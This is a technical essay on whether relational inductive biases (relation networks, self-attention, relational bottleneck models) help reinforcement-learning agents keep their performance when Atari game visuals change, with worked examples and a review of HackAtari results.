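# Do relational inductive biases let reinforcement-learning agents generalise to visually changed environments?

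## The question and the parts of an agent that bear on it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a numerical reward. Some researchers build agents whose networks compute relations between objects, such as whether one object is to the left of another or whether a key fits a lock. They hope these agents will cope with situations they did not meet in training. The built-in assumption that outcomes depend on relations between entities is called a relational inductive bias. Whether it helps in an environment that looks different from the training environment depends on which part of the agent the difference affects.

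### From screen to action

At each time step an agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward. In Atari video games, a common test bed, the observation is an image of the screen, the actions are joystick moves and the reward is the change in score. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, or to probabilities over actions. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

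$$R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the step at which the game ends, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point scored a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored now. The formula has no term for balls, paddles or enemies, so the agent learns to distinguish them only if doing so raises the return.

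The standard way of learning from the screen goes back to Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, DQN, estimates the expected return of each legal action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. It received the video, the reward, the list of legal actions and a signal for the end of a game, but no information specific to any game. Preprocessing turns each 210 × 160 colour frame grey, shrinks it, crops it to 84 × 84 pixels and stacks it with the three frames before it, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. *Pixel to policy* (2023) found that in Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, an agent without stacked frames was poor at sensing the ball's direction and improved once it had them.

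The network is convolutional. Its first layer slides 16 filters, each an 8 × 8 window of weights, across the picture in steps of four pixels, and each filter gives a high number wherever the patch beneath it matches its pattern. A second layer slides 32 filters of size 4 × 4 over the result in steps of two, which produces a 9 × 9 grid with 32 numbers in each cell, or 2,592 in all. The next layer has 256 fully connected units, each with a separate weight for every one of those numbers, and the last layer has one output for each action. Later agents often reuse a larger version from 2015, which has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters, and 512 fully connected units. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes this version in full.

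A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position in the image, so an object that moves produces the same response in a new place. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) therefore describes convolutional networks as shift-invariant feature recognisers. That description fits the filters but not the fully connected layer after them, which has separate weights for each position. A pixel agent maps screen images to actions through a convolutional network of this type, with no built-in objects or relations between objects.

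### Inductive bias and its relational form

Training data rarely determine a single solution. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) uses a definition from earlier work, in which an inductive bias is whatever leads a learning algorithm to prefer one solution over another independently of the data. For example, fitting a straight line to a scatter of points assumes that the relationship is linear. This bias reduces the data needed when the relationship is roughly linear, but makes predictions less accurate when it is not.

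Battaglia and colleagues define a relational inductive bias as one that constrains relationships and interactions among entities in the learning process. An entity is anything with attributes, such as a stone with a weight and a diameter. A relation, such as "heavier than", holds between entities. They concede that this definition is not precise or formal. To apply it to a network layer, they ask what its entities are, which of them can interact, and where the layer reuses the same function. In a fully connected layer, all entities interact and no function is reused, so the bias is weak. A convolutional layer lets only neighbouring grid cells interact and reuses one function across the image. A graph network, their own proposal, takes a set of nodes and edges, so the designer or the data can determine which entities interact, and the order of the entities makes no difference.

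By this standard, a pixel agent already has a relational inductive bias between neighbouring patches of the picture. The dispute over relational agents concerns relations between objects. Two common ways to compute these relations are the relation network, which applies one learned function to every pair of objects and sums the results, and self-attention, which gives each object a weighted mixture of information from all the others.

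The idea of using relations to help agents generalise is older than deep learning. *Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens, 2001) began a line of work that describes states, actions and policies in first-order logic, a language of objects and predicates. In a world of stackable blocks, for example, above(S, A, B) means that block A is above block B in state S, and an agent can use the same predicate for blocks C and D. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018), which gives this example, brought the approach to neural networks so that agents could learn relations that the older systems had taken as background knowledge.

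The move from logic to networks also changed the agent's input from symbols to pixels, and I think the change of input matters more for the present question. In the logical setting, the agent is given each block as a symbol, and the description leaves out the block's paint unless someone writes a predicate for it, whereas an agent that starts from pixels has to find the block first.

Later work has kept the definition but put the bias in different places. *Grid-to-Graph* (Jiang, Minervini and colleagues, 2021) puts it in the input, as a graph whose edges follow written rules. For example, left(a, b) holds whenever a's horizontal coordinate is smaller than b's. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for replacing absolute representations of objects with relative ones.

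### A chain with four links

An agent can be pictured as a chain that turns pixels into objects, objects into relations, and relations into an action. The object extractor is the part that turns an image, or the game's memory, into a list or map of objects. An agent is object-centric if its policy receives extracted objects, whether or not it also computes relations between them.

The agent that Zambaldi and colleagues built uses a small convolutional network to turn the screen into a grid of feature vectors, then tags each cell with its horizontal and vertical position. It treats every cell as an entity. Self-attention compares each cell with all the others, a pooling step condenses the result into one vector, and a small network turns that vector into action probabilities. Treating cells as entities deliberately assumes little about objects, roughly that a thing is whatever sits at a point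 in space. Battaglia and colleagues warn that convolutional features do not directly correspond to the objects in a scene, and in 2018 they knew of no method that could reliably extract discrete entities from sensory data.

Now take one moment of Breakout on the reduced 84 × 84 screen. The ball is at column 60, row 50, counting from the top left, and is falling straight down. The paddle is at column 40, row 76. The table follows two alterations through an idealised chain. (The paddle slides sideways in ordinary play, so the example raises it to a row that it never occupies in training.)

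| Link | Original scene | Ball recoloured | Paddle raised by 8 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Ball and paddle in familiar shades | Ball's pixels differ | Paddle's pixels appear higher up |
| Objects | Ball (60, 50), paddle (40, 76) | Same list, if the extractor still finds the ball | Ball (60, 50), paddle (40, 68) |
| Relations | Ball 20 columns to the right, 26 rows above | Same, if the list is the same | Ball 20 columns to the right, 18 rows above |
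| Action | Move right | Move right | Move right, with less time to spare |

Recolouring the ball changes the pixels, but a good extractor keeps that change from reaching the relational part of the agent. If the extractor misses the ball, the relational part cannot relate it to the paddle, however well it was trained. Preprocessing also affects how much the input changes. Agents that convert frames to greyscale receive a new colour only as a new brightness, so two colours of equal brightness give them identical input.

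Raising the paddle also changes the pixels, but an extractor that works at any position still recognises the paddle and gives it an unfamiliar coordinate. The change first matters when the agent represents relations between objects. The ball is still to the right of the paddle, and only the vertical gap between them has shrunk.

A pixel agent processes the same two alterations differently. Each cell of the 9 × 9 grid in the 2013 network covers a patch of 20 × 20 pixels. The ball and paddle are 26 pixel rows apart, so no cell covers both, and the fully connected layer has to relate them. Raising the paddle by eight pixel rows moves the filters' response up by one cell, to weights that were never trained on a paddle. More generally, Jiang and colleagues say that with filters that move one cell at a time, information needs N layers to travel N cells. They add that shallower networks leave distant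 relationships to fully connected layers, whose weak relational bias can hurt generalisation.

### What can change in an environment

An appearance change alters colours, textures, backgrounds or sprites, but not the rules or the objects' positions. An arrangement change alters the number, combination or position of familiar-looking objects. A rule change alters how objects behave or what earns reward, but not their appearance.

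Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) give an example of each kind of change in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Their examples come from HackAtari, a suite of Atari games that they modify by overwriting values in the game's memory. The appearance change recolours the objects in a game. The arrangement change shifts the player's protective shields in Space Invaders to the right by one or three pixels, which people often fail to notice. The rule change is in Pong, a table-tennis game in which the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down. In the altered version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, whose task is still to return it.

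That Pong variant also tests for a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but that the task doesn't depend on. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height indicates the ball's height, and a policy can do well in training by tracking that paddle instead of the ball.

The same distinctions appear outside Atari. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use the example of a block-stacking agent to distinguish new block colours from new configurations and larger numbers of blocks. New colours are a change in appearance, while new configurations and larger numbers both count as changes in arrangement.

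These labels describe the game rather than the image. Shifted shields also change the pixels, and a frozen opponent soon leads to screens that never occurred in training. "Visually changed" is therefore ambiguous, and a result about moved objects does not show how an agent will perform when objects are repainted.

### "Purely statistical" agents, and two questions in place of one

People who favour relational designs sometimes contrast them with "purely statistical" agents. I know of no agreed definition of that phrase, but in practice it usually means a pixel agent. The closest idea is what Battaglia and colleagues call the "end-to-end" philosophy, which minimises prior assumptions about representation and computation and avoids hand-engineered structure.

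Relational agents differ from non-relational ones in what a designer builds in before the data arrive. Both kinds are statistical in the ordinary sense, since every learned agent fits its parameters to a sample of experience. A literal contrast between "statistical" and "relational" agents therefore doesn't separate them, and there is a long-standing subfield called statistical relational learning. Zambaldi and colleagues train their relational agent in the same set-up as its non-relational control, which has convolutional blocks in place of attention. Convolutional networks also have an inductive bias built in.

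Given this chain, the original question divides into two. The first is whether relational structure helps when the relations change because familiar objects appear in new places, numbers or combinations, and the second is whether it helps when only appearances change and every relation stays the same.

The argument for relational inductive biases is direct when the relations between objects change, because a module that applies one function to all pairs of objects does not have to learn each arrangement separately. Zambaldi and colleagues give the example of a ball, which can be to the left of a square whether the two are a centimetre or a kilometre apart.

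The argument is incomplete for visual changes. The relational module works on the extractor's description of the scene, so a new colour is harmless only if that description stays the same or the learned relation ignores the part that changed. A relational agent whose features are sensitive to colour might therefore fail at the first recolouring, while an agent with no relational module might handle every recolouring if its extractor is excellent. A common experiment compares a relational agent that receives clean object lists with an agent that receives pixels. The two agents differ in both the extractor and the relational module, so a better score for the relational agent does not show which difference was responsible.

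### How to read the scores

Most experiments on these questions are zero-shot tests, in which researchers train an agent, change the environment and measure its performance with no further training. Kirk and colleagues also rule out any use of data from the test environments before the evaluation.

Raw scores from different games are not comparable, so researchers usually convert them to human-normalised scores:

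$$\text{HNS}=\frac{A-R}{|H-R|}$$

$A$ is the agent's average score, $R$ that of a player who acts at random and $H$ that of a human. If random play earns 2 points and a human 30, an agent with 16 points scores 0.5. Papers differ in the human players they use for comparison: *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) defines a score of 1 as average human performance, whereas Blüml and colleagues take their reference scores from professional game testers.

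To summarise scores across many games, researchers often report the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the scores. Suppose eight runs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.2 and 14.1. The plain mean is 2.25, higher than seven of the eight scores, and the IQM is 0.6. According to *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Breakout is one of the games that agents master so easily that their scores inflate a plain mean. The median also resists outliers, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found it substantially uncertain even with 50 runs, and the IQM much less so.

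Neither figure alone measures how much of its skill an agent kept. That requires retained performance, which is the score in the changed environment as a share of the score in the original, with both measured from a stated zero point. Blüml and colleagues report a similar measure, the relative change in score, and set zero at the score of random play in each version of a game. They need separate baselines because a modification can make a game easier or harder for random play. If random play scores 2 points in the original and 10 in an easier variant, an agent that scores 30 in both has kept 20 of its 28 points above random play, or about 71 per cent.

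## Which changes a relational module can ignore

A relational module is invariant to a change if its output is exactly the same with or without the change, for every input. The rest of the agent then receives the same input as before, so the action stays the same, and this requires no training. A module that is not invariant may still learn to give nearly the same output, but usually only over the range of changes that training covered. Each module's formula determines which invariances it has from the start, and these differ a good deal among modules called "relational".

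### The relation network

Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, designed the relation network to answer questions about pictures, such as whether any rubber object is the same size as the yellow cylinder. For objects $o_1,\dots,o_n$ it computes

$$\mathrm{RN}(O)=f\Big(\sum_{i,j} g(o_i,o_j)\Big)$$

Both $g$ and $f$ are small fully connected networks. The function $g$ takes the features of two objects, joined end to end, and returns a vector. The module adds up the vectors for all pairs, and $f$ turns the total into an answer. On CLEVR, a set of questions about rendered scenes, a network with this module answered 95.5 per cent correctly, compared with 92.6 per cent for people.

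Renumbering the objects only rearranges the terms of the sum, so the order of the objects doesn't affect the module's output. With ten objects the sum has a hundred terms, because it counts both orders of each pair and pairs each object with itself. Santoro and colleagues point out that an ordinary fully connected network would have to learn the same function separately for each of those pairs.

The module accepts any number of objects, but its output depends on that number. Going from three objects to ten increases the sum from nine terms to a hundred, so $f$ may receive a total far larger than any in training. In *Compositional Multi-Object Reinforcement Learning with Linear Relation Networks*, Mambelli, Träuble and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robot fingers to move one cube among several, and added layer normalisation to deal with this problem. Layer normalisation subtracts the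 mean of the output vector's components and divides by their spread. In their model $f$ is linear, so doubling the sum roughly doubles the output, and the division cancels that factor. They also proposed a version that needs less computation because it pairs each object only with the goal, which gives ten terms for ten objects.

The sum does not make the module ignore changes in objects' appearance. In some experiments, Santoro and colleagues gave the module a table with one row per object, listing its coordinates, shape, material, size and colour, with colour given as amounts of red, green and blue. These numbers are direct inputs to $g$, so recolouring one of ten objects alters 19 of the 100 terms in the sum. A colour that never occurred in training gives $g$ an input outside its training range, and the formula does not limit how much the output can then change.

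The problem is larger when the module starts from pixels. Each "object" is then a cell of a convolutional grid, tagged with its coordinates, and Santoro and colleagues note that a cell may contain background or texture. A new background colour can therefore change almost every term.

### Self-attention and message passing

The agent that Zambaldi and colleagues built also treats grid cells as entities, but relates them by self-attention. Three learned linear maps turn the feature vector $e_i$ of each cell into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of a query with a key (multiply matching components and add up) gives a score for each pair of cells, and the scores determine how much of each value goes into the output:

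$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)},\qquad a_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and the fraction, called a softmax, ensures that the weights are positive and sum to one. The relational part is the weight $w_{ij}$, which depends on both cells.

Reordering the cells reorders the outputs in the same way, and the agent's pooling step then removes the order by keeping only the largest value of each feature across all cells. Shifting the whole scene, however, changes the coordinates in each cell's features, and therefore the queries, keys and values.

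Information about appearance reaches the block's output through the values. The value $v_j$ is a linear function of $e_j$, which contains whatever the convolutional layers encoded about colour at cell $j$. A recolouring therefore changes the weighted sum of the values even if it leaves all the attention weights unchanged. Appearance also bypasses the attention through a residual connection, which adds $e_i$ itself to the block's output. *Abstractors and relational cross-attention* (Altabaa, Webb and colleagues, 2023) describes the output of self-attention as an entangled mixture of relational information and object features.

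The weights can also depend on colour. In Box-World, a puzzle game of keys and locks, each key has the same colour as the lock it opens, so weights that link the two might reflect only matching colours. Zambaldi and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with arbitrary colour codes for keys and locks, and the keys still attended to the locks they open.

Self-attention is a special case of message passing on a graph, in which each node collects messages from other nodes and then updates its own vector. Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, describe the message from object $j$ to object $i$ as $v_j$, an encoding of the sender's features. Graph networks can also put features on the edges. If the edges carry differences in position and the nodes carry no coordinates, shifting the whole scene leaves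 every message unchanged. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* notes that such a graph has the same invariance as the paper's own anchor-relative coordinates, which subtract one chosen object's position from all the others. Subtracting positions doesn't change colour, so any colour features on the nodes still enter the messages. Any invariance beyond invariance to the order of the objects depends on what the designer puts on the nodes and edges.

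### Differences and inner products

Suppose that the later layers receive only the result of comparing two objects. One way to compare feature vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ is to subtract them, which cancels any shift $t$ common to both:

$$(z_i+t)-(z_j+t)=z_i-z_j$$

Another is the inner product, which is the dot product under its more general name. It cancels any rotation $Q$ of the feature space common to both, because $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity matrix:

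$$(Qz_i)\cdot(Qz_j)=z_i^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,z_j=z_i\cdot z_j$$

The same holds for reflections, including swapping the same two components in every vector. In general, subtraction does not cancel a rotation, and an inner product does not cancel a shift.

In a small example, three objects lie on a line, and each is described by a vector of its position, its amount of red and its amount of blue. Object A is red and at position 2, so its vector is (2, 1, 0). Object B is red and at position 5, and object C is blue and at position 9. All three can be recoloured in the same way by a tint, which adds one unit of red to each object, or by a swap, which exchanges each object's red and blue amounts.

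| Output | Pair | Original | All shifted by 3 | All tinted red | Red and blue swapped | Only B turned blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenated pair | A, B | 2,1,0,5,1,0 | 5,1,0,8,1,0 | 2,2,0,5,2,0 | 2,0,1,5,0,1 | 2,1,0,5,0,1 |
| | A, C | 2,1,0,9,0,1 | 5,1,0,12,0,1 | 2,2,0,9,1,1 | 2,0,1,9,1,0 | 2,1,0,9,0,1 |
| | B, C | 5,1,0,9,0,1 | 8,1,0,12,0,1 | 5,2,0,9,1,1 | 5,0,1,9,1,0 | 5,0,1,9,0,1 |
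| Difference | B − A | 3,0,0 | 3,0,0 | 3,0,0 | 3,0,0 | 3,−1,1 |
| | C − A | 7,−1,1 | 7,−1,1 | 7,−1,1 | 7,1,−1 | 7,−1,1 |
| | C − B | 4,−1,1 | 4,−1,1 | 4,−1,1 | 4,1,−1 | 4,0,0 |
| Inner product | A, B | 11 | 41 | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| | A, C | 18 | 60 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| | B, C | 45 | 96 | 47 | 45 | 46 |

A relation network's $g$ receives the concatenated pairs, which change under every alteration. The differences stay the same under the shift and the tint, but the swap reverses their colour part. The inner products stay the same only under the swap.

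When only B turns blue, no method of comparing the full vectors gives the same results as before, because the colour relations have changed. A and B used to match in colour, and now B and C do. Repainting a single sprite, such as the ball in Breakout, is a change of this type. A module that receives only the position differences 3, 7 and 4 is unaffected by all four changes, because it receives no colour information.

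The example also shows how values carry colour through self-attention. If the vectors themselves serve as queries, keys and values, without scaling by $\sqrt d$, object A scores 5 with itself, 11 with B and 18 with C. The softmax puts 99.9 per cent of the weight on C, so the output for A is nearly C's vector, (9, 0, 1). After the swap, the scores and weights are the same, but the output is nearly (9, 1, 0).

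These invariances apply to the vectors that the module compares, which in practice are the outputs of learned layers. Applying a linear map $W$ before a subtraction preserves invariance to a shared shift $t$, since $W(z_i+t)-W(z_j+t)=W(z_i-z_j)$. Inner products, however, are generally not invariant to a rotation applied before $W$, because the inner product of two mapped vectors is $z_i^{\top}W^{\top}Wz_j$. A convolutional encoder is nonlinear, and there is no particular reason to expect a change in the screen's appearance to shift or rotate all the object vectors in the same way.

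### The relational bottleneck

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, use the term relational bottleneck for any mechanism that lets only relations pass from perception to the layers that reason. If the input is a set of objects $x_1,\dots,x_N$, those layers receive only

$$R=\{r(x_i,x_j)\}_{i\neq j}$$

where $r$ takes two objects and returns a relation between them. A task counts as relational if some $R$ of this form contains everything in the input that bears on the right answer. For such a task the bottleneck discards nothing useful and leaves fewer wrong solutions to search through.

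Taken literally, the definition is weak, because the $g$ of a relation network also takes two objects and returns a vector, and it could just copy the first object. The actual restriction comes from how the models compute $r$. Webb, Frankland and colleagues recommend inner products and review three models that use them.

*Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) introduced the oldest of these modules, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). Its encoder turns images into vectors, one image at a time. A separate recurrent network, the controller, produces the answer but never receives these vectors. The two are connected by a memory, which stores each image vector with a label that the controller writes for it. When a new image arrives, the ESBN takes the dot product of the new image's vector with every stored vector and turns the results into weights.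 It then passes the controller the weighted mixture of labels, along with a number for how close the match was. Rotating all the image vectors in the same way doesn't change their dot products, so the controller's inputs stay the same.

Webb, Sinha and Cohen tested the ESBN on rules about 100 characters, such as whether two characters are the same or which one completes a pattern like ABA. They held some characters back from training and used only those in the test. With 95 held back, the ESBN scored at least 95 per cent on all four tasks. For same/different judgements it needed just two training characters, which make four problems. Relation networks and Transformers (networks built from self-attention layers) also handled new characters on some tasks, but not when training covered so few characters.

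Part of the generalisation is due to temporal context normalisation, which the other networks in the comparison also used. This step subtracts each feature's mean over the sequence of images and divides the result by the feature's spread. Webb, Sinha and Cohen report that generalisation was significantly worse without it. In the three-object example, it would cancel the shift and the tint before any relational module received the objects, so even concatenated pairs would be invariant to both.

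Kerg and colleagues (2022) simplified the idea further in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*. Their CoRelNet computes a table of dot products between all object vectors, applies a softmax to each row, and feeds the resulting similarities to a small fully connected network. They trained it on images of shapes made of five squares and tested it on shapes made of six. When the task was to judge whether two rows of objects followed the same pattern, CoRelNet scored 97.7 per cent and a Transformer scored 50.3, no better than guessing. When the task was only to judge whether two objects were the same, the models did about equally well, with the Transformer at 96.3 per cent and CoRelNet at 94.7.

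Kerg and colleagues' most direct evidence for the bottleneck comes from removing it. On tasks like those of the ESBN, they gave the network the object vectors as well as the similarities, and average accuracy on new objects fell. The rest of the network was the same, so the drop is hard to attribute to anything but the extra features.

The Abstractor of Altabaa and colleagues is self-attention with one replacement. It keeps the weights but mixes symbols $s_j$ in place of the values:

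$$A_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j$$

A symbol is a vector that identifies an object without describing it, for instance by its place in the list. In the example above, the output for A would be very close to $s_C$ both before and after the swap. But the weights still come from the objects' features, so a new colour that alters the scores can change the mixture of symbols. Altabaa and colleagues also offer a version that chooses symbols partly by features, and they acknowledge that it weakens the bottleneck.

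Designers of these models have to decide whether the comparison should be symmetric. A game may well need both symmetric relations, such as "same colour as", and asymmetric ones, such as "left of". Kerg and colleagues found that CoRelNet and the ESBN lost their ability to generalise when each object in a pair went through its own learned map before the dot product, although that version could in principle have learned the symmetric one. Altabaa and colleagues found the opposite for order relations. They put 64 random vectors in an arbitrary order and trained networks to judge which of two came first. The standard CoRelNet could not learn this, while the Abstractor and a CoRelNet with separate maps could. They explain that a symmetric inner product cannot represent an asymmetric relation, because $z_i\cdot z_j$ equals $z_j\cdot z_i$ and "before" and "after" therefore get the same score.

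The bottleneck also lets through some information about single objects, because CoRelNet's table includes the dot product of each object's vector with itself, which is the vector's squared length. This probably explains how CoRelNet reached 99.2 per cent on a task where the network had to judge whether the darker of two objects was on the left. Same/different relations alone cannot show which object is darker. Separate maps can let through more, because if one map returns a constant, the "comparison" is just a feature of the other object. A dot product is guaranteed to score identical objects above different ones only if their vectors have equal length, although Kerg and colleagues state that it always does. In the example, A scores 18 with C and only 5 with itself.

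CoRelNet and some Abstractors lack some of the relation network's invariances. CoRelNet's final network has a separate weight for each entry in the table, so it depends on the order of the objects and needs a fixed number of them. That is restrictive in a game where bricks vanish and enemies appear. *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2023) adds that CoRelNet is limited to relations between pairs. An Abstractor also depends on order if its symbols are assigned by list position.

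### What the encoder still has to do

None of the character and shape tests described above required the network to find objects in a cluttered scene, because each image or grid square contained at most one object. Encoding the images was also easy. Kerg and colleagues found that CoRelNet and the ESBN did well on new objects even with a random, untrained encoder, since it only had to give identical images the same vector and different images different vectors.

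Random encoders performed poorly once each shape had a coloured background and the rule depended on shape alone. Two identical shapes on different backgrounds are different images, so a random encoder gives them different vectors and their similarity drops. Trained encoders also struggled to ignore the colour, and often needed a strong penalty on the size of their outputs. The table of similarities was still free of raw features, but the similarities now depended on the background. For an agent that has to cope with repainted objects, I would give this result more weight than the near-perfect scores on new characters.

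### The price of discarding looks

In Ms. Pac-Man, ghosts are dangerous until the player eats a power pill, which turns them blue and edible for a few seconds. A module that receives only position differences gives the same output for a dangerous ghost three squares to the left and an edible one in the same place. The agent should flee the first and chase the second, but training can't teach the module to distinguish them because its inputs are identical in both cases.

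The ghosts normally have four different colours but all turn the same blue, so a table of colour similarities changes when they do. The agent could then learn to chase ghosts whenever they look alike, but this shortcut would fail in a version of the game where all the ghosts were one colour from the start.

Similarly, subtracting an anchor's position from the positions of other objects discards where the anchor itself is. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this loss and relies on fixed objects in the scene as landmarks.

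Kerg and colleagues measured a related limitation using a task in which models classify two objects as matching in colour, in shape, in both or in neither. On new shapes, CoRelNet scored 47.2 per cent and the Transformer 89.1. CoRelNet's single similarity per pair mixes colour and shape, just as the 11 for A and B in the example mixes 10 from position with 1 from colour. The Abstractor avoids this problem because it can compute several comparisons side by side. It clearly outperformed CoRelNet on the card game SET, where players compare cards by colour, number, pattern and shape.

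More comparisons do not help when a task depends on what an object is. Altabaa and colleagues call such tasks partially relational, and handle them by running an Abstractor in parallel with an ordinary encoder that passes features on. Webb, Sinha and Cohen had already asked whether the ESBN's strict separation was necessary, and suggested that training might encourage the separation without the architecture enforcing it.

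The Dual Attention Transformer, which Altabaa and Lafferty proposed in 2024, takes the mixed approach furthest. Some of its attention heads are ordinary ones that retrieve features, which Altabaa and Lafferty call sensory information. The others are relational and compute

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,\big(r(x_i,x_j)\,W_r+s_j\,W_s\big)$$

where $r(x_i,x_j)$ is a list of inner products under different learned maps, $s_j$ is a symbol for the sender, and $W_r$ and $W_s$ are learned matrices. The network joins the outputs of both types of head and processes them together. Altabaa and Lafferty call earlier designs such as CoRelNet subtractive, because they take information away, and their own additive.

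The additive design did well on ordinary benchmarks. With half its heads relational, it classified 89.7 per cent of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly, against 86.4 per cent for a slightly larger standard Transformer. It also predicted text better than a Transformer, although the advantage shrank as the models grew. On same/different puzzles it learned from fewer examples than a Transformer, and a version with only relational heads did marginally better than the mixed one. On tasks that suit it, CoRelNet did marginally better than either version.

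These experiments measure how much a network learns from a given amount of data or number of parameters. Altabaa and Lafferty tested on held-out examples of the kind they trained on, so the results do not show how well the design works when the appearance of objects changes. Its structure does not guarantee that it will ignore such changes either, because the sensory heads pass on colour and a residual connection adds each object's own features back in at every layer. The residual connection does this even in the version with only relational heads. A Dual Attention Transformer could use the colour of a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, but it would have to learn from its training data which other colours to ignore.

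## How pixel agents fail when the picture changes, and repairs that use no relations

A relational agent that keeps its score in a game whose visuals have changed is evidence in favour of relations only if an agent without them, trained with comparable care, does worse. The comparison therefore needs two baselines: the pixel agent as researchers usually train it, and the same agent after simple repairs that teach it to ignore appearance.

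### Early demonstrations

Farebrother and colleagues (2018) tested DQN agents in alternative modes of the Atari games they had trained on, and the agents' skill did not transfer. As Blüml and colleagues point out, those modes make the games more complex, so the agents may have failed because the task was harder. Gamrian and Goldberg (2019) changed how Breakout looked but kept its rules. Further training on the new images is the usual remedy in image recognition, but it had brought little benefit in reinforcement learning, so they used a second network to translate the new images into the style of the old ones.

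*Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested how agents perform when only the background changes. The agents played CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin at the far right. They trained on a single level for 100 million time steps using PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly in small, limited steps. They reached the coin every time with the training background, but in 34.6 per cent of attempts with new backgrounds. Standard methods for reducing overfitting did not improve this. The success rate was 34.1 per cent with a penalty on large weights, 31.5 with batch normalisation and 25.3 with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

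This is a harsh test because an agent trained on only one background has no evidence that backgrounds are irrelevant, and could even use a feature of the scenery to time its jumps.

### Editing a game's memory

The source code of the Atari games is proprietary, so researchers can't rewrite the rules directly. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) instead edits the console's working memory while the game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and setting them to 0 turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and giving them all the same value makes the cars drive in line.

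Finding the right cell takes some care. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both contain the height of the opponent's paddle, but the game overwrites cell 50 at every step, so only an edit to cell 21 has an effect. Some edits must be made at every step, others, such as a new maze, only when the game restarts. Delfosse and colleagues can also replace colours in the finished image, which works for any game but takes more computation.

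The rest of the program runs as before, so an edit can change a single feature. The 2024 version had 50 variations of 16 games. By 2025, Blüml and colleagues had expanded it to more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

Most of these variations are meant to make a game easier, or at least no harder. A lower score in a harder game proves little, since a competent player might also do worse. Blüml and colleagues therefore look for variations in which people keep or improve their scores. They argue that extra difficulty cannot explain why an agent's score collapses in such a game.

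### The agents and the people

Blüml and colleagues tested six pixel agents. DQN, C51, MDQN and i-DQN all estimate the value of each action. C51 predicts a distribution of returns instead of an average, MDQN adds a term to the reward that stabilises learning, and i-DQN trains a chain of value estimates in which each serves as the target for the next. PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly, and IMPALA gathers its experience from many copies of the game at once. Every agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game. Blüml and colleagues trained PPO themselves and downloaded the other five already trained, though C51 was available for only 12 of the 17 games. They ran 30 episodes per game and variation across three random seeds, with no further training.

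For the human comparison, they recruited players online for 15 games, with one variation of each. The players were aged 18 to 73, and none were professional gamers. Each played only one game, starting with the original for 10 to 15 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of scored play, then playing the variation for 15 minutes. The main text gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. Either figure is about nine people per game.

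Human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, and by a wide margin in 11 of them. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player. They fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changes the maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players may have been tired, and may also have settled on a safe route that the new maze did not have.

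The human and agent tests are not quite equivalent. The human players all played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice, and could keep learning while they played it, whereas the agents' weights were frozen. Some of the human improvement may therefore come from practice, and the human test was not strictly zero-shot. Its results do support the narrower claim that most of these variations are no harder for people.

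### What happened to the scores

The interquartile mean of the human-normalised scores dropped significantly for every agent across 32 variations of 17 games. IMPALA did best of the pixel agents, but still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games from the human study. Even so, its average over all the variations remained above the level of the professional testers who supplied the reference scores.

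Those two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. An agent that falls from five times the human score to twice that score has lost 60 per cent of its performance but is still superhuman. A high score after a change can therefore reflect how good the agent was beforehand.

The reason for IMPALA's advantage is unclear. Blüml and colleagues mention its correction for outdated experience, its distributed data collection and its smoother policy updates, but did not test these separately. IMPALA also has a larger convolutional network than the value-based agents. PPO could have served as a control for network size, but the paper describes PPO's network as the standard small one in the main text and as an IMPALA-style one in the appendix.

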